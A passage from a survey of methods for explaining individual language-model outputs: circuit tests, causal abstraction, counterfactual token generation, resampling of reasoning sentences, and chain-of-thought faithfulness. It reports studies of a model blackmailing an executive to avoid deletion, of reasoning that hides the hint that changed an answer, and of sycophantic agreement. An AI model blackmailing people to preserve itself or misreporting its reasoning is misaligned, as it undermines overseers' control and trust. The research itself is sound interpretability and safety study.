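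They also copied activations between prompts from different bands, and the model's answer followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time in the four larger models. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Their procedure correctly found two mechanisms in these models.

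The results are easier to reconcile once one looks at what each study changed and what it tested:

| Study | What differed between prompts | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Edges and the signals they carry | Separate groups of circuits |
| Wu and colleagues | Template | Edges | Two groups with almost no overlap |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | Performance on the other variant | Works both ways for 43 of 136 pairs |
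| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Performance on the other bands, and swapped activations | Largely interchangeable |

Copying a rare word needn't require a different method from copying a common one. But a method that picks the second name in a pair would be right in one kind of sentence and wrong in the other. A model could therefore plausibly have one mechanism for copying words of any frequency and several for working out which name to copy.

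However, the first two studies relied mainly on structure, and the last one shows why that isn't enough. A better test for the name-completion task would extract several circuits for each name order, run each circuit on the other order, and then remove the "second item" signal from both kinds of sentence. If Franco and colleagues are right, removing the signal should hurt performance much more when the right name comes second. If it hurt performance equally in both cases, the two groups of circuits might be two descriptions of one mechanism.

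Both findings could also be true, because the same head can copy the answer on every prompt while the signals that direct it change with the template. An explanation that mentions only the head would then hold across templates, but an explanation of why the head copied "Mary" would have to change with the template.

### Neurons that are enough for one output

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, start from one output and look for a small set of neurons that keeps it in place when the prompt changes. They edit the prompt in many small ways and hold the chosen neurons at fixed values:

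precision = share of edited prompts on which the model still gives the original output

A set of neurons counts as sufficient if its precision reaches 0.9. The search starts with the neurons that contribute most in an attribution graph, adds those that raise the precision, and then removes any that aren't needed to keep the set sufficient.

In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, fixing an average of 1.53 neurons in Gemma-2-2B kept the output the same on 91.9 percent of edited prompts. For factual statements, fixing an average of 2.82 neurons did so on 92.6 percent. Fixing the ten largest contributors from an attribution graph kept the output the same on only 31 percent of edited prompts for sentiment and 50 percent for factual statements.

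The method holds each neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation across the edited prompts. This shows that a few neurons can force the output if their activations are raised high enough, but their normal activations on the original prompt may have been far too weak to do so. Yu and colleagues found neurons that kept the model writing in Chinese. When they held these neurons fixed while the model completed English sentences, it switched to Chinese 89.4 percent of the time. The neurons can therefore control the language of an answer, but this doesn't show that they cause the model's ordinary English answers.

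A researcher would turn such a result into an explanation by holding the neurons at the values they had on the original prompt. The researcher would also need to compare the precision with what it is when no neurons are fixed. If the model keeps its answer on 85 percent of the edited prompts in that case, a precision of 92 percent means that fixing the neurons has only a small effect.

### When can a task circuit be cited for one answer?

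A task circuit is a reasonable first hypothesis when the prompt closely matches the ones used to find it, including in its template and the position of the relevant words. Researchers can then test the circuit on the prompt itself with a few extra runs.

Suppose GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary", which leads "John" by 3.0 logits, and the lead is 0 on a matching sentence with unrelated names. The first test keeps the circuit's edges as they are and corrupts all the others. If the lead is still 2.7, the new score is 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9, and the circuit is enough to produce most of the lead on this prompt.

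This test should preserve only the edges in the circuit. Many studies preserve all of a selected component's outgoing edges, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The second test corrupts the circuit and leaves everything else alone. If the lead drops to 0.2, the answer depended on the circuit. If it only drops to 2.5, the rest of the model could have produced "Mary" without the circuit, which is then at most one of several ways the model could reach that answer.

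Passing both tests is evidence that something in this circuit produced the lead of "Mary" over "John". It doesn't show that every part of the circuit contributed, since some parts may matter only on other prompts. To claim that the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend less to "John", a researcher has to corrupt the signal between them on this sentence and check that attention to "John" rises and the lead of "Mary" falls.

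## Can two different explanations of the same output both pass the tests?

Two different circuits in the same model can both pass the tests at the end of the previous section. Two algorithms can also both predict every result that researchers have measured. Such explanations are sometimes compatible, but sometimes one is wrong and nobody has yet run the experiment that would show it.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

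A circuit identifies the parts of a model that matter, but many explanations also describe the algorithm those parts carry out. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test such descriptions in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, pairs each intermediate step with a place in the network, and makes matching interventions on both. If the results always match, the causal model is a "causal abstraction" of the network, which means it leaves out detail but gets the causal relations right.

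Their first example is a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate sum:

S = x + y

output = S + z

Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons, L, holds S. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), then reruns the first input with the activations at L copied from the second run. This is an interchange intervention, a patch whose result the researcher can predict from the algorithm. Making the same swap of S in the causal model gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 12.

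However, this particular swap can't tell the hypothesis apart from two rivals. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6. A less regular second input separates the candidates:

| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 |
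| x + z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |

Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs, which here means a million swaps. Someone explaining only why the network output 6 for (1, 2, 3) keeps that input fixed and can copy from 1,000 possible inputs.

Even all 1,000 swaps do not rule out one rival explanation, in which L holds x and y separately and a later layer adds them. Copying everything at L would still replace both numbers, so the output would be the same as if L held their sum. The swaps therefore show that L plays the causal role of a sum, but not that the network has added the numbers by that point. To find out, the researcher would have to look for a part of L that carries x alone and swap only that part.

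Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models that judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right on 88 percent of a hard test set, and its internal steps partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm from logic. An older type of network scored 46 percent, and its steps did not match the algorithm. Researchers now usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

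### Counting the explanations that fit

In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux and three co-authors did this in 2025 for very small MLPs that compute Boolean functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, a network could contain several error-free circuits, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Researchers call this non-identifiability, because the evidence does not single out one explanation.

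A later series of posts repeated the exercise on XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of its subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and often neither of two such subcircuits contained the other. Testing the best two on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the normal range did not settle which was the better explanation.

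Interventions tested the explanations better. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, setting neurons inside the circuits to normal values slightly favoured one candidate explanation. Setting them to extreme values was uninformative, because the neurons saturated and nearly every candidate passed. Setting neurons outside the circuits to extreme values changed the network's output, although those neurons were irrelevant according to both explanations.

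*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then patched each circuit as a whole, and separately patched everything outside it. The same candidate as before did clearly better when everything outside the circuit was patched. But that candidate had several versions, with the same neurons connected in different ways, and they all scored the same.

Larger networks probably have more cases where different explanations of the same output pass the same tests. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that small networks had significantly more equivalent circuits when their hidden layers were wider. It found only a weak relationship between training methods that encourage sparse connections and circuit uniqueness.

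Many different circuits can pass the same test. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The lead is 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. Any five of the components are enough to keep "Paris" on top, since 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. There are 252 ways to choose five components from ten, and for each choice, the five left out work just as well. All 252 circuits pass if the test requires only that "Paris" stay on top, but they all fail if it requires a lead close to 3.

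But a stricter test doesn't always help. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can have several circuits that share few connections and are all faithful to the same behaviour. This is because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final vector.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons taken from language models' attribution graphs and found that more than one subset could be sufficient. In the experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits that looked different mostly did the same job. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not interchangeable. It concerns explanations filed with regulators, who would normally see the result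 of only one set of choices.

### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

The addition example assumed that the sum sits in its own group of neurons. In practice, information may be spread over a whole layer, so researchers first use a reversible function to convert the layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the result back into activations. The function is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the activation space.

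In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the function mapping a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be anything, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer's activations still distinguish all possible inputs, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

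This happens roughly because, under these assumptions, an unrestricted function can recover both inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Since the function carries out the algorithm itself, the match gives no evidence about whether the network does.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested an algorithm for the name-completion task whose one intermediate step records the order of the two names. With a flexible enough function, the algorithm reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the function produced a nearly perfect match from the start of training.

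These functions worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared during fitting. The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

### What does the same method find in a random network?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some saliency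 maps do.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many random networks and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Each random network has to go through the same search, because a flexible enough method could find something in any network.

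The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer of BERT, but no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were significant. The other layers may still carry the information, since a word's embedding reveals much about its part of speech and random layers don't erase it. The test shows only that a probe's success is weak evidence that the layer computed the property.

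This control needs adapting for a single output, because a model with random weights would almost never answer "Paris". The paper's milder options, such as randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, are easier to use on one prompt. Suppose patching a chosen direction restores 2.7 of a 3.0 lead, and none of 100 random directions restores as much. Then p = 1/101, about 0.01, provided the researcher chose the direction without using this prompt.

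A low p-value is evidence that an explanation does better than chance, but it can't show which of two such explanations is right. More data wouldn't help if both fit equally well. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

### Choosing between explanations of one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which rival explanations can be told apart. An input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to 0 and checks the output. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both neurons all pass for either value of X.

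The paper separates them by setting one neuron to 1 when X is 0. This works as a test of the network in general, but it can't be used to explain the output for X = 1, where both neurons are already 1. Setting the neurons to 0 works instead:

| | Output with everything outside the circuit at 0 | Output if A is set to 0 | Output if B is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | not applicable | 1 | 1 |
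| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. Once a candidate fails such a test, it stays excluded, so further interventions can only reduce the number of candidates. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish between those that remain.

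One response to non-identifiability is that many explanations that seem to conflict are compatible. Williams and colleagues point out that a single step in one explanation can have a lower-level mechanism. For example, "L acts as the sum of x and y" and a detailed account of the neurons in L can both be true. "A was enough" and "B was enough" are also both true for X = 1, and they conflict only if someone adds that the other neuron played no part.

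Evidence can favor one of two explanations of a single output only if they predict different results for some intervention on that input. For example, the swap from (4, 6, 9) should give 13 if L holds x + y and 16 if L holds y + z. Even a researcher who believes that the network has one true algorithm needs such a difference to have evidence for preferring one explanation.

Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. In the two-neuron example, this would lead to the wrong answer, because an explanation with one neuron is simpler than one with both. It also gives no basis for choosing between A and B, which are interchangeable. "Smallest" is ambiguous too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows this with a network that combines its components by XOR, on which four definitions of a minimal circuit disagree. Two components that always carry the same value cancel out under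 XOR, so removing both never changes the output, but removing only one can. Removing components one at a time therefore makes the pair look indispensable.

Simplicity is an even weaker guide when there is only one output to explain. The simplest program that reproduces a single "Paris" always prints "Paris". It becomes a bad explanation only when we use it to predict what happens after an intervention.

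Testing an explanation on new inputs can show that it is overfitted, as testing on unfamiliar names did for Sutter and colleagues. But failure on another prompt doesn't refute an explanation of the original prompt's output, since a model may use different mechanisms on different prompts. The closest substitute for new inputs is to hold back some interventions on the original prompt. A researcher could choose an algorithm using swaps from 20 other prompts, then test its predictions on swaps from 20 more, patching them all into the original prompt.

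Researchers can also restrict the functions that convert activations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with a linear function rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, as one would expect of a meaningful match. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear functions, but that they can't formally justify the preference. Linear functions sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so these functions too may have been learning part of the task.

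One prompt isn't enough to determine even a linear function. A rotation of a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, far more than a few swaps can determine. The researcher therefore has to fit the function on other prompts, and should fix it before testing it on this one. The function could still pick out a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described, so comparing the result with patching the whole component remains useful.

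Finally, some practical questions can be answered without choosing between algorithms. Someone who asks whether the first number mattered to the answer 6 can change it from 1 to 4 and see the network output 9. All the algorithms in the first table give 9 for that input. In general, the measured effect of an intervention on one prompt is the same whichever explanation is correct. But the evidence may not settle whether the mechanism is located in a given component, or whether that component carries out a particular step.

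An engineer who wants to know what would happen if L failed needs to know which sum L holds. If L's value drops to 0, the network should output 3 if L holds x + y, but 1 if it holds y + z.

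## How can causes be traced through an answer of many tokens?

Most interpretability methods explain why a model favoured one next token over another. People usually ask about longer outputs, for example why an assistant recommended a particular drug or refunded the wrong customer. The software feeds each chosen token back into the model, so each token results from the computation so far and also helps cause the tokens that follow.

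*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who the British head of state is and starts by stating the current year. The model will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it writes "2021" and King Charles if it writes "2024", so the name is almost determined before the model reaches it. An explanation of the name could correctly point to "2021" without explaining why the model wrote "2021".

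### Choosing the token to explain

It is usually more informative to explain the point where the outcome was still open. To find such points, Bigelow and colleagues swapped in the likely alternatives at each token of a GPT-3.5 answer and generated continuations. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when the outcomes suddenly converged on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. A researcher who wants to know why the model answered "Mia Sara" should therefore start with token 34. Some of these points are at unexpected tokens, such as punctuation marks and spaces.

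A behaviour like refusing a request may not correspond to any single token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds attribution graphs for selected tokens and combines them into one graph per sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows the prompt's influence through all generated tokens and adds it up over any chosen stretch of the answer. Both approaches analyse the text the model wrote, so neither shows what it would have written otherwise.

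### The random draw is part of the cause

As in the France example, a change inside the model may alter the sampled word on one draw but not another. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the software outputs "yes" if the random number u is below 0.6. Changing an activation lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.3. If u was 0.2, the answer stays "yes", but if u was 0.5, it becomes "no".

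If nobody recorded u, we can infer from a "yes" only that u was below 0.6. Half of that range is above 0.3, so there is a 50 percent chance that changing the activation would have changed this answer. With a fresh draw of u, the altered model would output "no" 70 percent of the time, but that figure describes its general behavior rather than what would have happened on this occasion.

### Rerunning an answer with the same noise

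Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) extend this comparison to whole texts in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. They save the state of the random number generator at each token, edit a word, and regenerate everything after the edit with the same random numbers.

In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. When it sampled tokens with fresh random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. When it reused the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical, but the story ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Changing the name therefore changed the ending, even though the name seems irrelevant to the plot.

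Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply the idea to changes inside the model. Their method also works when nobody saved the random numbers, because it samples noise that would have produced the observed text. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences mentioned Rome. Small differences in early tokens also accumulated and changed other details. For example, a museum established in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one established in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

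These results depend on an assumption about how the two runs share their noise. With three possible words, even the order in which the software lists them can matter. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities as follows, and u is 0.32 in both runs:

| | yes | no | maybe | Word if the list starts with "yes" | Word if the list starts with "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | no | no |
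| Altered run | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | yes | no |

In the first ordering, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" although "no" gained far more probability than "yes" did. Both papers avoid this with the Gumbel-max method, which gives each word its own random number:

chosen word = the word with the highest value of (log probability + that word's noise)

The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution so that each word is chosen with its assigned probability. In the example, the intervention multiplies the probability of "no" by 1.5 and that of "yes" by only 1.17. If "no" had the highest total before the intervention, it still does afterward, so the answer stays the same.

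Experiments that only count how often each token appears can't show which method is right, because all the methods produce the same frequencies. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only option if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every token's score and picks the highest. But a sampler need not work that way, and *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) develops alternatives. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always makes the observed token more likely to reappear. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles an old one.

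The natural choice for a real output is the sampler that the software used, if its operator kept the code and the random state. Even then, an edit that adds a word shifts the words after it, so the researcher has to decide which of the original random draws to use for each word of the new answer.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Researchers can avoid the question of shared noise by averaging over the noise. They cut a text off at some point, edit or remove a sentence, generate many continuations, and compare how often each outcome occurs.

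In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method on DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only the continuations whose new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original.

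The importance of a sentence is the distance between the two sets of final answers:

importance = sum over answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here q is the share of continuations that reach a given answer when the model keeps the sentence, and p is the share when it writes something different. Suppose that with the sentence, 90 percent of continuations answer "19" and 10 percent answer "20", and that without it the split is 50–50. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The score measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a sentence that introduces an error can score as highly as one that corrects an error.

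One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

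However, a removed idea can return a few sentences later, much as later components can compensate for an ablated one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer returned. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system facing deletion can blackmail an executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

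The comparison for plans is partly circular, because continuations that never mention a plan to blackmail are probably less likely to end in blackmail, regardless of what the removed sentence contributed. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten replacement sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while replacements with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail completely. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or overrode them, so an edit that doesn't change the outcome is weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter.

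Later work suggests that many answers don't depend on any one sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found at least one highly important sentence in 87 percent of samples where a model wrongly agreed with the user, but in only 13 percent of correct samples. Correct reasoning may contain several steps that are each enough to support the answer. If so, every sentence can score low on importance even though the reasoning as a whole was essential to the answer.

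*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined reasoning that switched between refusing a request and complying with it. For each switch, it compared 100 final responses from just before with 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. But with samples this size, a shift of 10 percentage points can easily go undetected when the refusal rate is near 50 percent.

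### Was it the sentence or its position?

If an error near the end of a solution does more damage than one near the start, the reason may be its position, because the model has few chances left to correct it. Moving the same text to different positions can test this. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) put a conflicting wrong answer at the start, middle or end of 500 worked solutions to school maths problems. As a control, it also put a sentence with no answer at the end. If the wrong answer changes the result only at the end, and the sentence with no answer doesn't change it there, both content and position matter.

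Task difficulty can matter even more. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Numerical errors carried through 16 times as often on a harder set of arithmetic problems as on school maths problems. Across 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the variation their statistical model explained, and the type of corruption for 0.8 percent. A sentence's effect in one answer is therefore weak evidence of what a similar sentence would do in another.

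A model may also continue in the direction it has already taken. Macar and colleagues tested this using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They picked 40 cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening of its reasoning into a prompt that had no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any sentence. Since the hint was gone, its influence must have come through the text already written. Singling out one sentence as the cause would be misleading in such a case.

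Resampling can also make an irrelevant early step look important, because it redraws every later step too. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it, and then issues the refund. Only the decision affects the outcome, and it favours a refund 40 percent of the time. In the run under investigation, the agent gave a refund.

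| Step | Refund rate if the step and everything after it are redrawn | Refund rate if the step is kept and everything after it is redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 100% |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 100% |

Redrawing the lookup appears to matter as much as redrawing the decision when the results are compared with the refund that actually happened. Shah solves this by attributing the outcome to the latest step whose redrawing still clearly changes it, which here is the decision. The two-sided comparison in *Thought Anchors* also identifies the decision, because it is the only step whose rates differ between the two columns.

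### What resampling and internal methods each establish

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish three levels of causal question about a chain of thought. They can be illustrated with a sentence in which a model decides to check its arithmetic:

| Question | Method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model's activations turn this sentence into the next token? | Patching or an attribution graph | What the model would have gone on to write |
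| How does this sentence change the range of answers the model reaches? | Resampling | How the model used the sentence internally |
| How much more likely did this sentence make the text that the model actually wrote? | Removing the sentence and rescoring the existing text | Whether another text would have led to the same answer |

Wei and colleagues developed a method for the third question. It removes each sentence in turn and measures how the probability of every later sentence changes, without generating new text. A solution of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens needs roughly 150 passes through the model, depending on the length of the question. Resampling the same solution with 100 continuations per sentence takes 14,400 continuations. If these end at about the same point as the original, they average half its length, or about 2,100 tokens, and total about 30 million tokens.

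Different methods agree only loosely. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The rank correlation with their resampling scores averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes its indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in an unnatural state. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that the attention-based scores were no better than choosing the most recent steps at predicting which earlier steps a sentence logically builds on.

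A researcher could combine these methods by using resampling to find the token where an answer was decided, patching a component at that token, and generating 100 continuations with the patch in place. If the patch changes how often the model gives the same final answer, that would connect the component to the whole answer, not only the next word.

### Tracing a long agent transcript

An agent's transcript is harder to study because the agent's actions change what it sees next. *CausalFlow* (2026) notes that changing one step means rerunning all the later ones. For a 50-step transcript, resampling each step 100 times takes 100 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 127,500 steps, if the new runs are as long as the original. Finding steps that cause a failure only in combination takes further runs. Rerunning an agent with real tools could also issue a real refund thousands of times, so Shah's demonstrations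 use simulated tools. Models hosted by a company may not reproduce the original run exactly, because their calculations vary slightly with how the servers group requests.

Conversations raise a similar problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's later messages unchanged. This isolates the reply's effect on the model, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

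Internal methods are also expensive for long answers. Tracing every token of a 4,200-token answer would take 4,200 attribution graphs. Patel and colleagues paid 5 to 60 cents per graph for automatic labels, so at those prices labelling alone would cost between $210 and $2,520.

Patching also needs two comparable runs, which agents rarely provide. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often tried to use buttons and search boxes that didn't exist when browsing live websites. To create matching pairs, they took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and removed that action from its list of options. The agent then invented an action only 38 percent of the time, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

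The researchers found that a simple classifier could partly predict an invented action from the model's activations before the model wrote the first token of its response. It scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the activations along the classifier's direction corrected 85 percent of the invented actions but spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. Adjusting selected attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9 percent of the invented actions. The direction could therefore control the behaviour, but the researchers could not trace the failure to a small set of components.

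Macar and colleagues expect that resampling would take much less computation if the cut points were chosen carefully. If the outcome of a 50-step run is settled at one point and doesn't change after that, a researcher can find the point by cutting in the middle and repeatedly halving the remaining range. This search takes about six cuts, or 600 continuations instead of 5,000, but it could miss the cause in a run where the likely outcome changed back and forth.

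## Do explanations in words, from the model or from its activations, report the cause?

Resampling a long answer can take thousands of runs, while anyone can read a written explanation in a minute. Language models readily produce such explanations, and it is tempting to accept them as accounts of why a model gave its answer. But a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so a fluent and sensible one can still name the wrong cause. The risk depends on where the text comes from:

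| Source of the text | Could the text have caused the answer? | How it can miss the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model writes before it answers | Yes, because the model reads this text while producing the answer | Something in the prompt can affect the answer directly, without appearing in the reasoning |
| An explanation the model gives afterwards | No | The model may make up a plausible reason |
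| A description by another model that reads the activations | No | The other model may guess, or describe what an activation contains without showing what it does |

### Does written reasoning mention the hint that changed the answer?

The resampling experiments in the previous section showed that written reasoning can affect the answer, but the text may still omit something else that affected it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. If a hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same, the prompt has influenced the answer through a shortcut that bypasses those steps.

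Researchers usually test for shortcuts by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. A 2025 Anthropic study used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time.

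Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation to 79.4 percent for a hint that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

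DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this study, but that doesn't show that its reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for counting a hint as acknowledged was broader, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

The measured acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the criterion. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For hints about a professor's opinion, the first method gave a rate of 53.9 percent and the second gave 97.3 percent. The two can differ because a model can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of its own analysis.

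People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero percent.

These tests can misjudge single answers. Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it. The settings made the runs as repeatable as possible, but hosted models can still vary, so a few switches may have happened by chance. In those cases, reasoning that did not attribute the switch to the hint was accurate. The tests also cover only the planted cause, so reasoning that mentions the hint may still be wrong about the answer's other causes.

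*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, the May 2026 paper that builds one attribution graph per sentence, doesn't need a planted hint. It links the sentence graphs into a map of the model's internal computation, builds a second map from the model's average activations on each written sentence, and treats a large mismatch between the two as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four sets of questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method classified 69 to 78 percent of the reasoning texts correctly, compared with 53 to 74 percent for a language model that judged the text.

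However, "correctly" here means in agreement with human annotators, who looked for signs such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. The annotators didn't know what had caused each answer, and the method learned from their labels. The result therefore shows that circuits help predict these human judgments, but it doesn't show that circuits reveal when reasoning omits the cause.

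### Asking the model afterwards

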